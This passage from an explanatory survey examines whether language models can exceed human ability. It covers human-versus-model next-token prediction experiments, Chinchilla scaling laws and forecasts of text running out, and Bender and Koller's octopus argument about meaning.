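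In a later thread under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading: the task is harder than being a human in the sense that someone with human ability can't do it perfectly, which is also true of chess or of calculating the digits of pi. Another commenter wrote that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to how low a particular system's loss will get, but that training keeps rewarding improvement after the system reaches human ability. That is enough to answer the plateau argument, and Kulveit didn't dispute it.

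### Whether lower loss remains beyond human skill

Separating three questions makes the dispute about Yudkowsky's essay easier to follow. The first is whether a model could lower its loss by becoming better than people at something. The second is whether training would lead it to do so. The third is whether anyone could get the resulting ability out of the model with a prompt.

One such list of primes on the internet is enough to answer the first question, because it refutes the claim that a copy of the writers would predict as well as anything could. The argument depends only on the order of the numbers and the definition of the loss, so it needs no assumption about networks.

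The example does not show how much lower the loss could go. Some of the loss comes from chance, which no skill can remove. If a writer flips a coin and reports the result, the best possible loss on "heads" or "tails" is ln 2, or 0.69, for any predictor. The made-up words in Yudkowsky's essay come close to this. He imagines a mind that hears three nonsense words from you, has perhaps read everything you've posted online, and gives your next nonsense word a probability of 20%. Kulveit replied that such a mind belongs in philosophical thought experiments, and that a merely very intelligent one wouldn't waste much effort on such strings. No reply from 2020 to 2022 included an estimate of how much of the remaining loss was chance and how much a smarter predictor could remove.

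### Whether training would find it

Training may never produce a skill that would lower the loss, for instance because the reward for it is tiny, as it is for playing like Stockfish. Narrowing eight suspects down to two saves only 1.39 nats on a single token of a whole novel. But following the plot also helps predict thousands of other words in the book, while factoring helps predict almost nothing except lists of factors. Next-token prediction therefore seems more likely to produce superhuman skill at reading than at factoring.

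*Updates on 2023/1/6* (2023), a page of notes on language models, describes neural networks as lazy learners, which learn all the easy things before any of the hard things. On this account, models were not superhuman at most tasks because nobody had trained them directly for those tasks, and they learned mathematics or humour only as far as it helped them predict the next word.

Another obstacle is the amount of computation available for each token. A writer may take days over a paragraph, as Yudkowsky points out, but GPT-4 has to predict each token in about 200 sequential steps. The September 2022 essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* explains that GPT-3 has a fixed number of steps, so further training might improve its arithmetic on somewhat harder problems, but some problems will always need more steps than it has. The list of primes goes straight from the product to the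 factor with no working in between. Once the numbers are large enough, no amount of training will enable a network of a given size to find the factor in one pass.

A commenter under *The Limit of Language Models* argued that a model's structure restricts what it can do at least as much as its training does. DragonGod agreed to add this to the post, but saw such restrictions as specific to particular models and not as limits on text prediction. That is true of each restriction by itself, but every model has some structure, so the limits of a real GPT-N would depend on the one it has.

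A fixed number of steps might leave a model worse than people at one thing and better at another, so this obstacle does not set the limit at human level. It does undermine the plateau argument, because a network may be unable to copy a writer who thinks for a week and so may fall short of human level.

Chess provides the most direct evidence, because researchers can compare what a network learned with what it could have learned. Adding search to Maia 1900 improved its predictions of human moves, so training had missed some of the available improvement. Ruoss and colleagues' network shows that a network can play with great skill in a single pass, but it learned from Stockfish's estimate for every legal move. Learning from Stockfish's game records alone helped far less.

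The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the question, because the systems behind them were trained on more than text prediction. In 2024 a commenter in the later thread under Yudkowsky's essay called the capabilities of a pure GPT-N an academic question. By then developers were adding artificial training data and training on human feedback. The commenter also thought *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* was better than Yudkowsky's essay, because it made the same valid point without claiming that predicting text is harder than being human.

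### Whether a prompt could draw it out

Suppose training did produce a superhuman skill. A user gets to see only the model's predictions, and these may or may not reveal what the model worked out in order to make them. The examples from the debate differ in this respect:

| Beginning of the text | What a good predictor works out | What it then writes |
|---|---|---|
| "10403," in a list of products and their primes | The factors | 101 |
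| A scientific paper, up to the results section | How the experiment turns out | The result |
| Three made-up words from someone it knows a lot about | How that person invents words | A fourth made-up word |
| "A solution to the alignment problem:" | Who would write such a heading | That person's attempt at a solution |

The model's skill is easy to use in the first two cases. A user can add a number to the list to get its factors, or describe a planned experiment and let the model write the results. In the other two cases, the model uses its skill to imitate the right person, and the user sees only what that person would have written.

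*ASoT Thoughts on GPT-n*, a forum post, takes the last case as typical. It argues that each character GPT-n simulates is at most about as intelligent as the smartest human in the training text, and that prompting it with "A solution to the alignment problem:" will therefore never work. (The alignment problem is how to make advanced AI do what people intend.) This would limit what users can get from the model to human level, even if what it had learned was not limited in that way. The ChessFormer models that beat the best players in their training data are evidence against a strict form of this limit. But they did so by removing mistakes, which would not produce a solution that nobody in the training text could find.

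A commenter under *The Limit of Language Models* described a model that combines both situations. Asked about an experiment that no one has done, it works out the true laws of physics, then writes what humans would say given the result. The commenter considered such a model smart but not dangerous, unless it predicted the output of a superintelligence, which would require generalising to something that didn't exist when people wrote its training text. Another commenter strongly disagreed about the danger, arguing that a system with superhuman ability could do enormous harm even if everything it wrote looked human. Neither disputed that the model's knowledge could be useful to whoever wrote the prompt.

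In *Simulators*, janus suggests prompting a model to predict people who are still looking for the truth and who ask good questions along the way. Some people had proposed asking GPT-N for an article from 2,000 years in the future that explains how to solve alignment. A model with unlimited ability might give a useful answer to that prompt, but a model with limited ability would do better with janus's approach, because an article presents finished results in an order that suits its readers, which is probably a bad order in which to discover them. If one of the predicted people guesses at an answer too early, the rest of the text may only defend the guess.

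Early evidence supported this advice. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Sutskever mentioned recent work showing that GPT-3 did much better at tasks such as mathematics when asked to show its reasoning step by step. The "Professor Smith" prompt, which only described an excellent speaker, had helped much less. Writing out steps also gets around the limit on computation, because each new token gives the model another pass. A model that can't factor 10,403 in one pass might still try the primes one at a time in writing.

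In his other comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano explains why this matters for the ceiling. A user who wants to know how a news story will end can ask the model to predict the ending directly, or to predict a person who is thinking it through. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps in human thinking, which lead to correct conclusions in the model for the same reason they do in people. Christiano expected the second method to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically important work. In the limit, a model would have almost no use for human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then, so people would still have to find out by experiment which method works better.

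## Who predicts text better, people or models?

Much of this debate rested on the assumptions that people predict text at some known level and that GPT-3 had not yet reached it. In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked on LessWrong where a human would be on the loss curves in the GPT-3 paper. He had gathered from a conversation that he would predict the next word of random internet text about as well as GPT-2 and significantly worse than GPT-3. He wrote that, if so, he would expect advanced AI to take a bit longer.

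The point where the loss curve crosses the human level is a milestone worth forecasting if predicting text as well as a human requires human-level intelligence. But GPT-3 had trouble with questions about cheese in a fridge. If it already predicted text better than people, that assumption was wrong, and crossing the human level meant much less than it seemed to. This is why a better score for the model pushes the date back.

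### A human perplexity of 12

The answers to Kokotajlo's question contradicted each other. One cited slides by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which gave perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for humans. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so people seemed to be well ahead.

The models' figures come from the Penn Tree Bank, while the human figure comes from a different collection, the One Billion Word benchmark. GPT-2 did only somewhat worse on the second collection, with a perplexity of about 43, so this mismatch matters less than the fact that nobody had measured how well people predict either collection. As Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) explain in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, the human figure of 12 comes from a 2017 study in which people rated sentences from 0, "clearly inhuman", to 3, "clearly human". For each source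 of sentences, the study divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. It fitted a curve relating this ratio to perplexity for some early language models, then extended the curve far beyond the best model to reach the ratio for human writing.

That ratio was about 8 to 1, because the raters judged one human sentence clearly inhuman for every eight they judged clearly human. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that if the raters had never made this mistake, the method would have given humans a perplexity of 1, which would mean that people can predict every word of a page they have never seen.

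LAMBADA, the last-word test, was the only test with figures for all three. GPT-3's perplexity was 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with them. An OpenAI blog post put people between 1 and 2 but gave no source. LAMBADA's creators had kept only passages for which two people independently supplied the right word, so people were bound to do well.

### 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power

From this evidence Gwern guessed that GPT-3 had about twice the error of a human, and a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis* works out what closing the gap would take. In simplified form, the essay's scaling formula is

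loss = 1.73 × x^(−0.048)

where x is the computing power used in training, as a multiple of GPT-3's. Ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 10%. Gwern assumed that humans have a loss of 0.86, half of GPT-3's, and solving for x gives about 2.2 million.

Gwern introduced the calculation with the words "if we irresponsibly extrapolate", and it gave two dates. If the computing power of the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, one of them would be big enough in 2027, though Gwern noted that most people expected this trend to break down soon. The second date was 2038, when such a model would cost about $1 billion, down from about $10 trillion in 2020, if the price of a given level of performance halved every 16 months.

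The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed human loss. If people's loss were 1.5 instead of 0.86, the same formula implies that a model would need only about 20 times GPT-3's computing power to match them. If it were 1.8, GPT-3 would already predict text better than people.

The essay's main text uses a different human figure, 0.7 bits per character. At roughly four characters per token, this is a loss of about 1.94 nats per token. GPT-3's loss was 1.73, so by this figure it already predicted text better than people.

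One person who answered Kokotajlo did nearly the same calculation in the other direction and got 0.62 bits per character for GPT-3, just below a published range of 0.65 to 1.10 for human predictions of English. The respondent therefore thought GPT-3 was probably well past human level, but suspected that its lead came mainly from fine patterns that account for much of the uncertainty in text and carry little information that people care about. A commenter in another thread gave the example of guessing whether someone will write "That's" or "That is".

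This calculation isn't reliable either. Human figures in bits per character date back to 1951, when the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated from the results that English contains 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to treating this game as language modelling, because Shannon's players tried to name the actual letter, while a language model estimates the probability of each possible letter. Shannon also used a biography of Thomas Jefferson, which may be easier or harder to predict than text from the web.

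### Guessing the next word of a podcast

A proper comparison of people and models requires giving both the same text. A group of neuroscientists had done this by January 2021, when they posted *Thinking ahead*, the first version of their study. In the published version, *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues had people guess every word in the transcript of a half-hour podcast, about 5,000 words. They split the story into six parts and recruited 50 people online for each. The participants saw up to ten words at a time, typed a guess for the next word, and then saw the right one. All but the first group had listened to the story up to the point where they started.

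On average, a participant guessed 28% of the words correctly. Always guessing "the" would have scored 6%. GPT-2's top choice was right 36% of the time. The most common guess among the 50 people was right about 37% of the time, so as a group they did as well as GPT-2. Pooling guesses removes individual errors, as it did in the chess experiments. People have often cited the 28% and 36% figures as a win for the model, but those figures compare GPT-2 with the average individual.

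GPT-2 could also use up to 1,024 tokens of earlier text, while people saw ten words on the screen and had to remember the rest. Its guesses became more like people's as it received more context, up to about 100 words.

### Two games with web text

Shlegeris and colleagues, most of whom were at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran their experiments on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training text. In their first game, 60 people made a total of 18,530 guesses. They guessed random passages one token at a time and saw the right answer after each guess. The players were Redwood staff and advisers or members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour.

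| Who guessed | Text | Correct first guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | Podcast | 28% |
| Most common guess of 50 people | Podcast | 37% |
| GPT-2 | Podcast | 36% |
| Average person | Web pages | 29% |
| GPT-3 | Web pages | 56% |

GPT-Neo-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

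Part of the gap comes from the game itself, because people aren't used to splitting text into tokens, and a player who thinks of the right word can still pick the wrong token. The gap was considerably smaller on tokens that are whole words, which make up 62% of the text. This may be because players no longer had to deal with odd tokens, or because keeping only whole words removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. Memorised passages are a less likely explanation for the models' lead. On a related collection, GPT-Neo-1.3B picked the right token 54.5% of the time in text it had trained on and 54.7% in text it hadn't.

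Counting correct first guesses also doesn't measure what models are trained to do, which is to give the correct token a high probability. People can't write down 50,000 probabilities for each word of a web page, so in the second game 54 people saw the beginning of a text and two candidates for the next token, and estimated how likely the first was to be correct. One candidate came from the original text and the other from GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model.

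These comparisons are enough to work out the probability a person gives to the true token. Suppose the true token is Canberra, and someone considers Sydney half as likely and Melbourne a quarter as likely, with no other options. The three probabilities must add up to one, so Canberra's is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. In general,

h(y) = 1 / Σ h(x)/h(y)

where h(y) is the person's probability for the true token y and the sum runs over every possible token x, including y. To avoid asking about all 50,000, Shlegeris and colleagues asked only about tokens that GPT-2 small generated, and gave more weight to the ones it was less likely to generate. They also had to design the scoring carefully. A player who thought GPT-2 small wrote just like a person would otherwise have had good reason to answer 50% every time.

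The players' estimated perplexity was higher than that of any language model in the test. In the first version of the paper, Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that people are worse at predicting text than even a tiny two-layer model. In the revised version, they claimed only that people are worse than GPT-2 small.

This experiment has more problems than the first. The estimate combines answers from different people as if they all had the same probabilities in mind, and it covers only 120 tokens of text. People who are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs also get worse scores. Suppose two people both pick the right option nine times out of ten. The one who always says 90% has an average loss of 0.33, but the one who always says 99% has a loss of 0.47, even though both know the same amount about the text. The players could choose only eleven values, from 1% to 99%, and some found the scoring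 hard to understand. But the method tends to underestimate perplexity, especially for predictors very unlike GPT-2 small, so it may have made the players look better than they were.

The first game doesn't depend on people's ability to state probabilities, and the result of the second held when the researchers counted only tokens that were words. Together, the two games are good evidence that people are worse at next-token prediction than models with around a billion parameters. The comparison with GPT-2 small is closer. Fabien Roger, who designed the second game, later wrote that the original results were slightly overstated, but he was still confident that people lose badly to the smallest base models in practical use. No one has trained for next-token prediction the way professionals train for chess. Shlegeris and colleagues thought that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2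 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, but that even the best would probably lose to much larger models.

### Where the advantage comes from

Later evidence comes from reading times. People read predictable words faster, so their reading times give some idea of how strongly they expected each word. In early studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. Among models from around 2022 onward, those that predict text better match reading times worse, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025). Text is much more predictable to these newer models than to human readers.

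Oh and Linzen attribute models' better predictions mainly to memory. A child has met at most 100 million words of English by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. A model is therefore much more likely than a person to know that "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" ends with Tupelo. It can also look back at every earlier word in a text. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one, but people predict them less accurately. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts that weren't designed to test memory.

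Models do badly at predicting what people would guess, as opposed to what the writer wrote, so they are not better than people at every kind of prediction. Ilia (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT poorly reproduced the variety in people's guesses. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) found that most of the models it tested underestimated the probability of people's answers by several orders of magnitude.

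### Better prediction without greater ability

GPT-2 predicted web text about as well as people or better, but people were much better at writing a coherent page. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to give the right probability to all of them. Much of prediction is about sentence structure and word choice, which are of little use for most other tasks.

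A model can predict text better than a person overall and still miss what matters most. Suppose a murder mystery is 1,000 tokens long. The model is better at predicting word choice, which lowers its loss by 0.1 per token relative to the person's, or 100 in total. The person follows the plot and the model doesn't, which lowers the person's loss by 3 on each of ten tokens, or 30 in total. The model's total loss is then 70 lower than the person's, even though it can't identify the murderer.

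Small models predict text better than people on average, but they aren't close to being able to replace people in every writing job. This is a problem for the optimistic argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where Gwern's benchmark for true understanding is a model that predicts every string as well as a person could, and such a model could do any writing job. The argument could still hold because the benchmark covers every string, and a model that is better on average can be worse on the strings that require reasoning. But then average loss can't show when a model has reached human ability, so the date when loss crosses the human level can't be used as the date of human-level AI. The best evidence from the experiments suggests that GPT-3 had already passed the level that Gwern calculated models would reach in 2027 or 2038.

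*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that models may plan poorly even if they predict the next token better than people do, and that they may predict better only because they store more general knowledge.

The results are also a problem for the imitation ceiling, and an exchange in the comments on an early write-up of the experiments helps explain why. Matthew Barnett argued that a language model should count as human-level when people can't tell its long texts from real ones, since we build these models to write. Similarly, Barnett said, a robot that learns tennis by imitating players reaches human level when it plays as well as they do, whether or not it can predict their next muscle movement. Another commenter replied that if the task is to produce whatever a certain person would produce, that person is perfect at it by definition, and no AI could ever be superhuman.

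Training scores a model on predicting what other people wrote, and people get only about three tokens in ten right at this task. A model that predicts as well as a person therefore still has a lot to gain from further training. It's much less clear what it would learn, since remembering names better and predicting more accurately when someone will write "That's" would both lower the loss without making the model any better at science. The bare argument for a ceiling gets much of its appeal from defining human level as matching human text, which sounds like something people can already do because they write it all the time.

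## The claim that human text will run out

The data-supply version of the argument starts from the fact that further training of a text predictor takes more text, and people have written only a limited amount. In 2020, Gwern listed this shortage among the things that might stop scaling from working. The argument became a forecast with dates in 2022, after researchers at DeepMind, an AI company with the same owner as Google, worked out how much text a large model needs.

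### The cost of too little text

Until then, developers had mostly spent extra computing power on larger networks. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the computing power make the network 5.5 times larger but the training text only 1.8 times longer. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was much larger than GPT-3 but was trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

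Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance between network size and amount of text in three ways, and each time found that the two should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computing power, both should be roughly three times larger.

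One of the three methods was to fit a formula to the final loss of every model:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The second term is the extra loss from a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite text. Doubling the text shrinks the third term by about 18%.

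For Gopher, the second term is 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34, or 0.052, and the third is 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or 0.251. Gopher's shortage of text therefore added nearly five times as much to its predicted loss as its shortage of parameters. To test the prediction, DeepMind trained a model named Chinchilla with about the same computing power as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The table shows the formula's results for all three models, with totals calculated from unrounded terms.

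| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from finite network | Loss from finite text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.991 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

MT-NLG has almost twice as many parameters as Gopher but practically the same predicted loss. Even an infinitely large network trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's.

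Chinchilla did do better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, scoring 67.6% compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla also scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA without examples in the prompt, compared with Gopher's 29.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues took this as a sign that better modelling of the training text can by itself improve truthfulness, which is the opposite of what the average-author version of the argument predicts.

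The third decimal places above aren't reliable. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a later replication attempt by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the published formula as poorly fitted. The advice to use much more text is better supported, because two of the three methods didn't use the formula and Chinchilla beat Gopher.

That advice made text look scarce. By one of DeepMind's estimates, a model the size of GPT-3 should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what GPT-3 had. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion. (For the last of these, the fitted formula gives 1,426 trillion, so the estimates are very uncertain at that size.)

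### Nostalgebraist on the missing text

In July 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *chinchilla's wild implications* that language models were now limited by a lack of text, not by network size. More text would bring immense gains and more parameters almost none, so most of the recent landmark models were wastefully big. Developers would have reason to train a model with 500 billion parameters only if they could no longer get enough text, which nostalgebraist thought would be a great loss.

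Nostalgebraist wrote that web text might be running out, but that the research literature was too vague about how much usable text exists for anyone to know. The post was more definite about code and other specialised text, calling the entire supply "woefully tiny" compared with the gains that more of it would bring. It also assumed, as the DeepMind formula does, that a model is never trained on the same text twice.

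Chinchilla had already departed slightly from that assumption. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and 1.24 passes through DeepMind's main collection of web pages. It used only 13% of the available GitHub code because DeepMind had limited code to 4% of the training mix. A general model was therefore in no danger of running out of code in 2022, though a model trained mostly on code might have been.

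Other people soon estimated when the text would run out. Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, took a figure of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text from nostalgebraist's post and treated it as a hard limit. Training sets would reach that limit in May 2025 if they kept growing as they had since 2018, or in December 2023 if developers followed DeepMind's advice. After that, any further scaling would have to come from adding parameters.

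Nardo also expected the shortage to affect some subjects more than others. Anyone can generate unlimited exercises in elementary mathematics, but not unlimited facts about biology, so models should improve faster at elementary mathematics. Companies with large private collections of text, such as Facebook, would gain an advantage.

### The forecast of October 2022

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI, replaced the single figure with estimates of how fast the supply of text and the demand for it would grow. They projected demand in two ways. One extended the historical trend, in which training sets for language models doubled about every 15.8 months. The other combined forecasts of computing power with DeepMind's result that the best amount of training text grows with the square root of computing power.

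On the supply side, they separated high-quality text, which had passed some filter for usefulness or quality, from the rest. The filter is peer review for scientific papers, years of editing for Wikipedia, and perhaps the number of people who upvoted a link for web pages. To estimate the stock of high-quality text, they added up digitised books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion words), papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and public code (0.3 to 4.2 trillion), then assumed that these make up 30% to 50% of the total, as in existing training sets. Low-quality text was the much larger amount that people post on social media, blogs and forums.

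The table gives their middle estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Kind of text | Stock in 2022, trillions of words | Used up, by historical trend | Used up, by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 9 (4.6 to 17) | mid-2024 (2023 to 2025) | early 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Low-quality | 740 (69 to 71,000) | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |

The stock of low-quality text is about 80 times larger than the stock of high-quality text, but it lasts only about eight years longer on the historical trend. Demand doubles every 15.8 months, so it grows 80-fold in a little over six doublings, or about eight years. Even a very large error in the estimated stock therefore moves the date by only a few years, which makes the forecast more reliable than the enormous range for low-quality text suggests. A company also could not collect as much text as the top of that range. Villalobos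 and colleagues thought a single rich company could probably get about 100 trillion words, and that 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's messages, phone calls and video meetings.

The claim that high-quality text will run out by 2026 spread much more widely than its authors' caveats. Their summary that November, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), calls it unrealistic to assume that current trends will continue with no major improvement in how efficiently models learn from data. It puts the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of AI by 2040 at only about 20%, based on a poll of some of Epoch AI's staff.

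### Why the text lasted longer

People proposed several ways around the shortage. Developers could train on the same text more than once, train on images and recordings as well, or have models write new text. Villalobos and colleagues noted that model-written text would make the supply practically infinite, but they weren't sure how useful it would be. ESRogs, who commented on Nardo's post, expected developers to use it anyway and thought it would work if something checked the text before a model trained on it.

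In June 2024, a new version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised the forecast, estimating that models would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's summary gives two reasons for the change. The 2022 forecast had assumed that about half of high-quality text had to come from curated sources such as books and papers, but later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text, which made the estimated stock five times larger. Other experiments showed that models can train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The new estimate was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, up from about 10 trillion in the old forecast.

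*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 paper, was one source of the finding on repetition. It took up the 2022 forecast and examined what developers should do when text runs out, which it noted had already happened for most languages. By DeepMind's results, a model the size of MT-NLG should train on 11 trillion tokens, several orders of magnitude more text than most languages have.

The 2022 forecast was roughly right about demand. Its original middle estimate for all high-quality text was about 11 trillion tokens, at 0.8 words per token. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on more than 15 trillion. A single training set therefore outgrew the estimated stock in about the year Villalobos and colleagues predicted, but the stock turned out to be much larger than they thought.

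Demand for text has also grown because many developers train small models on far more of it than DeepMind's formula recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the usual rule from the Chinchilla paper, 20 tokens for every parameter, gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. The rule leaves out the cost of running the model, which is lower for a smaller network. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the rule, while GPT-3 and Gopher had between one and two. Epoch AI calculated that the text would last until 2027 if developers generally exceeded the rule by a factor of 5, and only until 2025 if they exceeded it by a factor of 100.

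Llama 3's training set was about a twentieth of the 300 trillion tokens. Private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook might hold several times as much text, bringing the total with the indexed web to perhaps 3,000 trillion tokens. But Villalobos and colleagues thought even this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and that privacy law and competition between the owners would keep most of it out of reach. Some publishers have also restricted the use of their public text, which reduces the supply.

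Late 2026 is inside the forecast range, and AI systems have not stopped improving. This isn't a clean test of the data-supply version, because the systems that proved the theorems of 2026 were trained heavily on things other than human text. Many people at the AI companies had expected to get around the shortage this way. Patel reports in *Will scaling work?* that almost all the lab researchers he talked to were confident they could get models to improve by self-play, as chess programs do, though they wouldn't tell him how.

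### Where progress would stop

If none of the ways around the shortage of text had worked, the formula would give the lowest loss any model could reach with a given amount of text. As the network grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving E + B/D^β.

| Text available | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens (Gopher's training set) | 1.941 |
| 3.2 trillion (Nardo's limit) | 1.819 |
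| 10 trillion (high-quality text, 2022 estimate) | 1.784 |
| 300 trillion (2024 estimate) | 1.726 |
| Unlimited | 1.690 |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the models DeepMind trained, and the 2024 estimate counts repeated text as if it were partly new. These losses also can't be compared with the 1.73 Gwern gave for GPT-3, which used different tokens and text.

The data-supply version of the argument predicts that progress will slow gradually and then plateau. Epoch AI estimated that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger networks could still bring gains equivalent to another hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off.

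None of the rows represents human level. E, the part of the loss that scaling can't remove, is the loss an ideal predictor of human text would still have, and people predict text far less well than that. If human level means predicting text as well as a person does, the experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that models had passed it long before any shortage of text.

If "human level" means human ability, a model's loss doesn't show where that level is. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, well above the average human rater's 34.5% and well below the experts' 89.8%. It got 92% on US foreign policy but only 32% on college mathematics, where guessing gives 25% and Gopher had scored 37%. If the world's text had run out at 1.4 trillion tokens, models might have stalled near Chinchilla's scores, better than most people at some subjects and little better than guessing at others. With twice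 as much text, they would have stalled at a different level.

### From "no more text" to "no more than human"

The argument that text will run out and the argument that models can't surpass their authors both begin with human text, so they are easy to run together. But one depends on how much people have written and the other on who wrote it. An endless supply of human writing would remove the shortage and leave the second argument exactly as it was. The housewarming conversation in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* is a pure case of the second, because the human limit there comes from the authorship of the text and would apply to any amount of it. (The claim that human text contains no superhuman examples is likewise about its content, not its quantity.)

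The top comment on Nardo's post, by jacob_cannell, is the clearest example of someone arguing from a shortage of text to a limit on ability. The commenter wrote that the current recipe for language models clearly "does not scale to AGI", meaning AI that can do whatever people can, because it is "vastly too data-inefficient". The evidence given was that the human brain learns language better from orders of magnitude less data.

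The comparison with the brain is sound, but it shows only that a model learns slowly. Nardo suggests an upper bound of 100,000 words a day for a person, at two tokens per word, or about 3.7 billion tokens over 50 years. Chinchilla was trained on almost 400 times as much. A slow learner might still match people if it had enough text. To reach the conclusion, jacob_cannell would also have needed an estimate of how much text a language model requires to do that, and a reason to think that amount exceeds the supply.

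Nardo drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same inefficiency, arguing that language models had done well despite wasting most of their text, so a better way of learning could take them much further. If a friend reaches the halfway point of a marathon in an hour and a half and you then learn that her shoelaces were untied, you should expect her to finish sooner than you had thought, since she may notice and tie them. Another commenter, Paradiddle, objected that nobody knew how to make a network learn as efficiently as a brain, whereas everyone knows how to tie shoelaces, and that a field can go a long time without the ideas it needs.

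Paradiddle was right that the shortage alone gives no reason to expect a solution, but learning methods have improved since. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach the same performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly because models made better use of their text. If that continues, the same stock of human writing will support better models, and the level at which they plateau will keep rising.

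## Essays that put the limit below human level

The best-known skeptics of 2020–2022 thought that a model trained only on text couldn't reach even ordinary human understanding, however much text it had, because text was the wrong thing to learn from. Some of them predicted what such models would fail to do, and those predictions have since been tested on later models. Others claimed that models don't mean anything by what they write, which could be true even of a model that never made a mistake. Several of the essays make both kinds of claim.

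### The octopus on the cable

The most careful argument about meaning is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in July 2020. The paper argues that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, the paper followed a long argument on Twitter in 2018.

Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

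M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what people use language to get across), and M is the set of pairs linking the two. For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with the speaker's wish to have a window open. Understanding means working out the intent from the expression. Text contains only expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't give a model enough to learn the pairs.

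"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) imagines two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands connected by an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. Then an angry bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

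Because of their argument about meaning, Bender and Koller expected any system trained only on form to fail a sensitive enough Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, and one of its suggestions was to take a stick, punch the bear and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it gave seven, six, ten, five and once no number. They argued that this problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced five weeks before the paper came out, could already do small sums.

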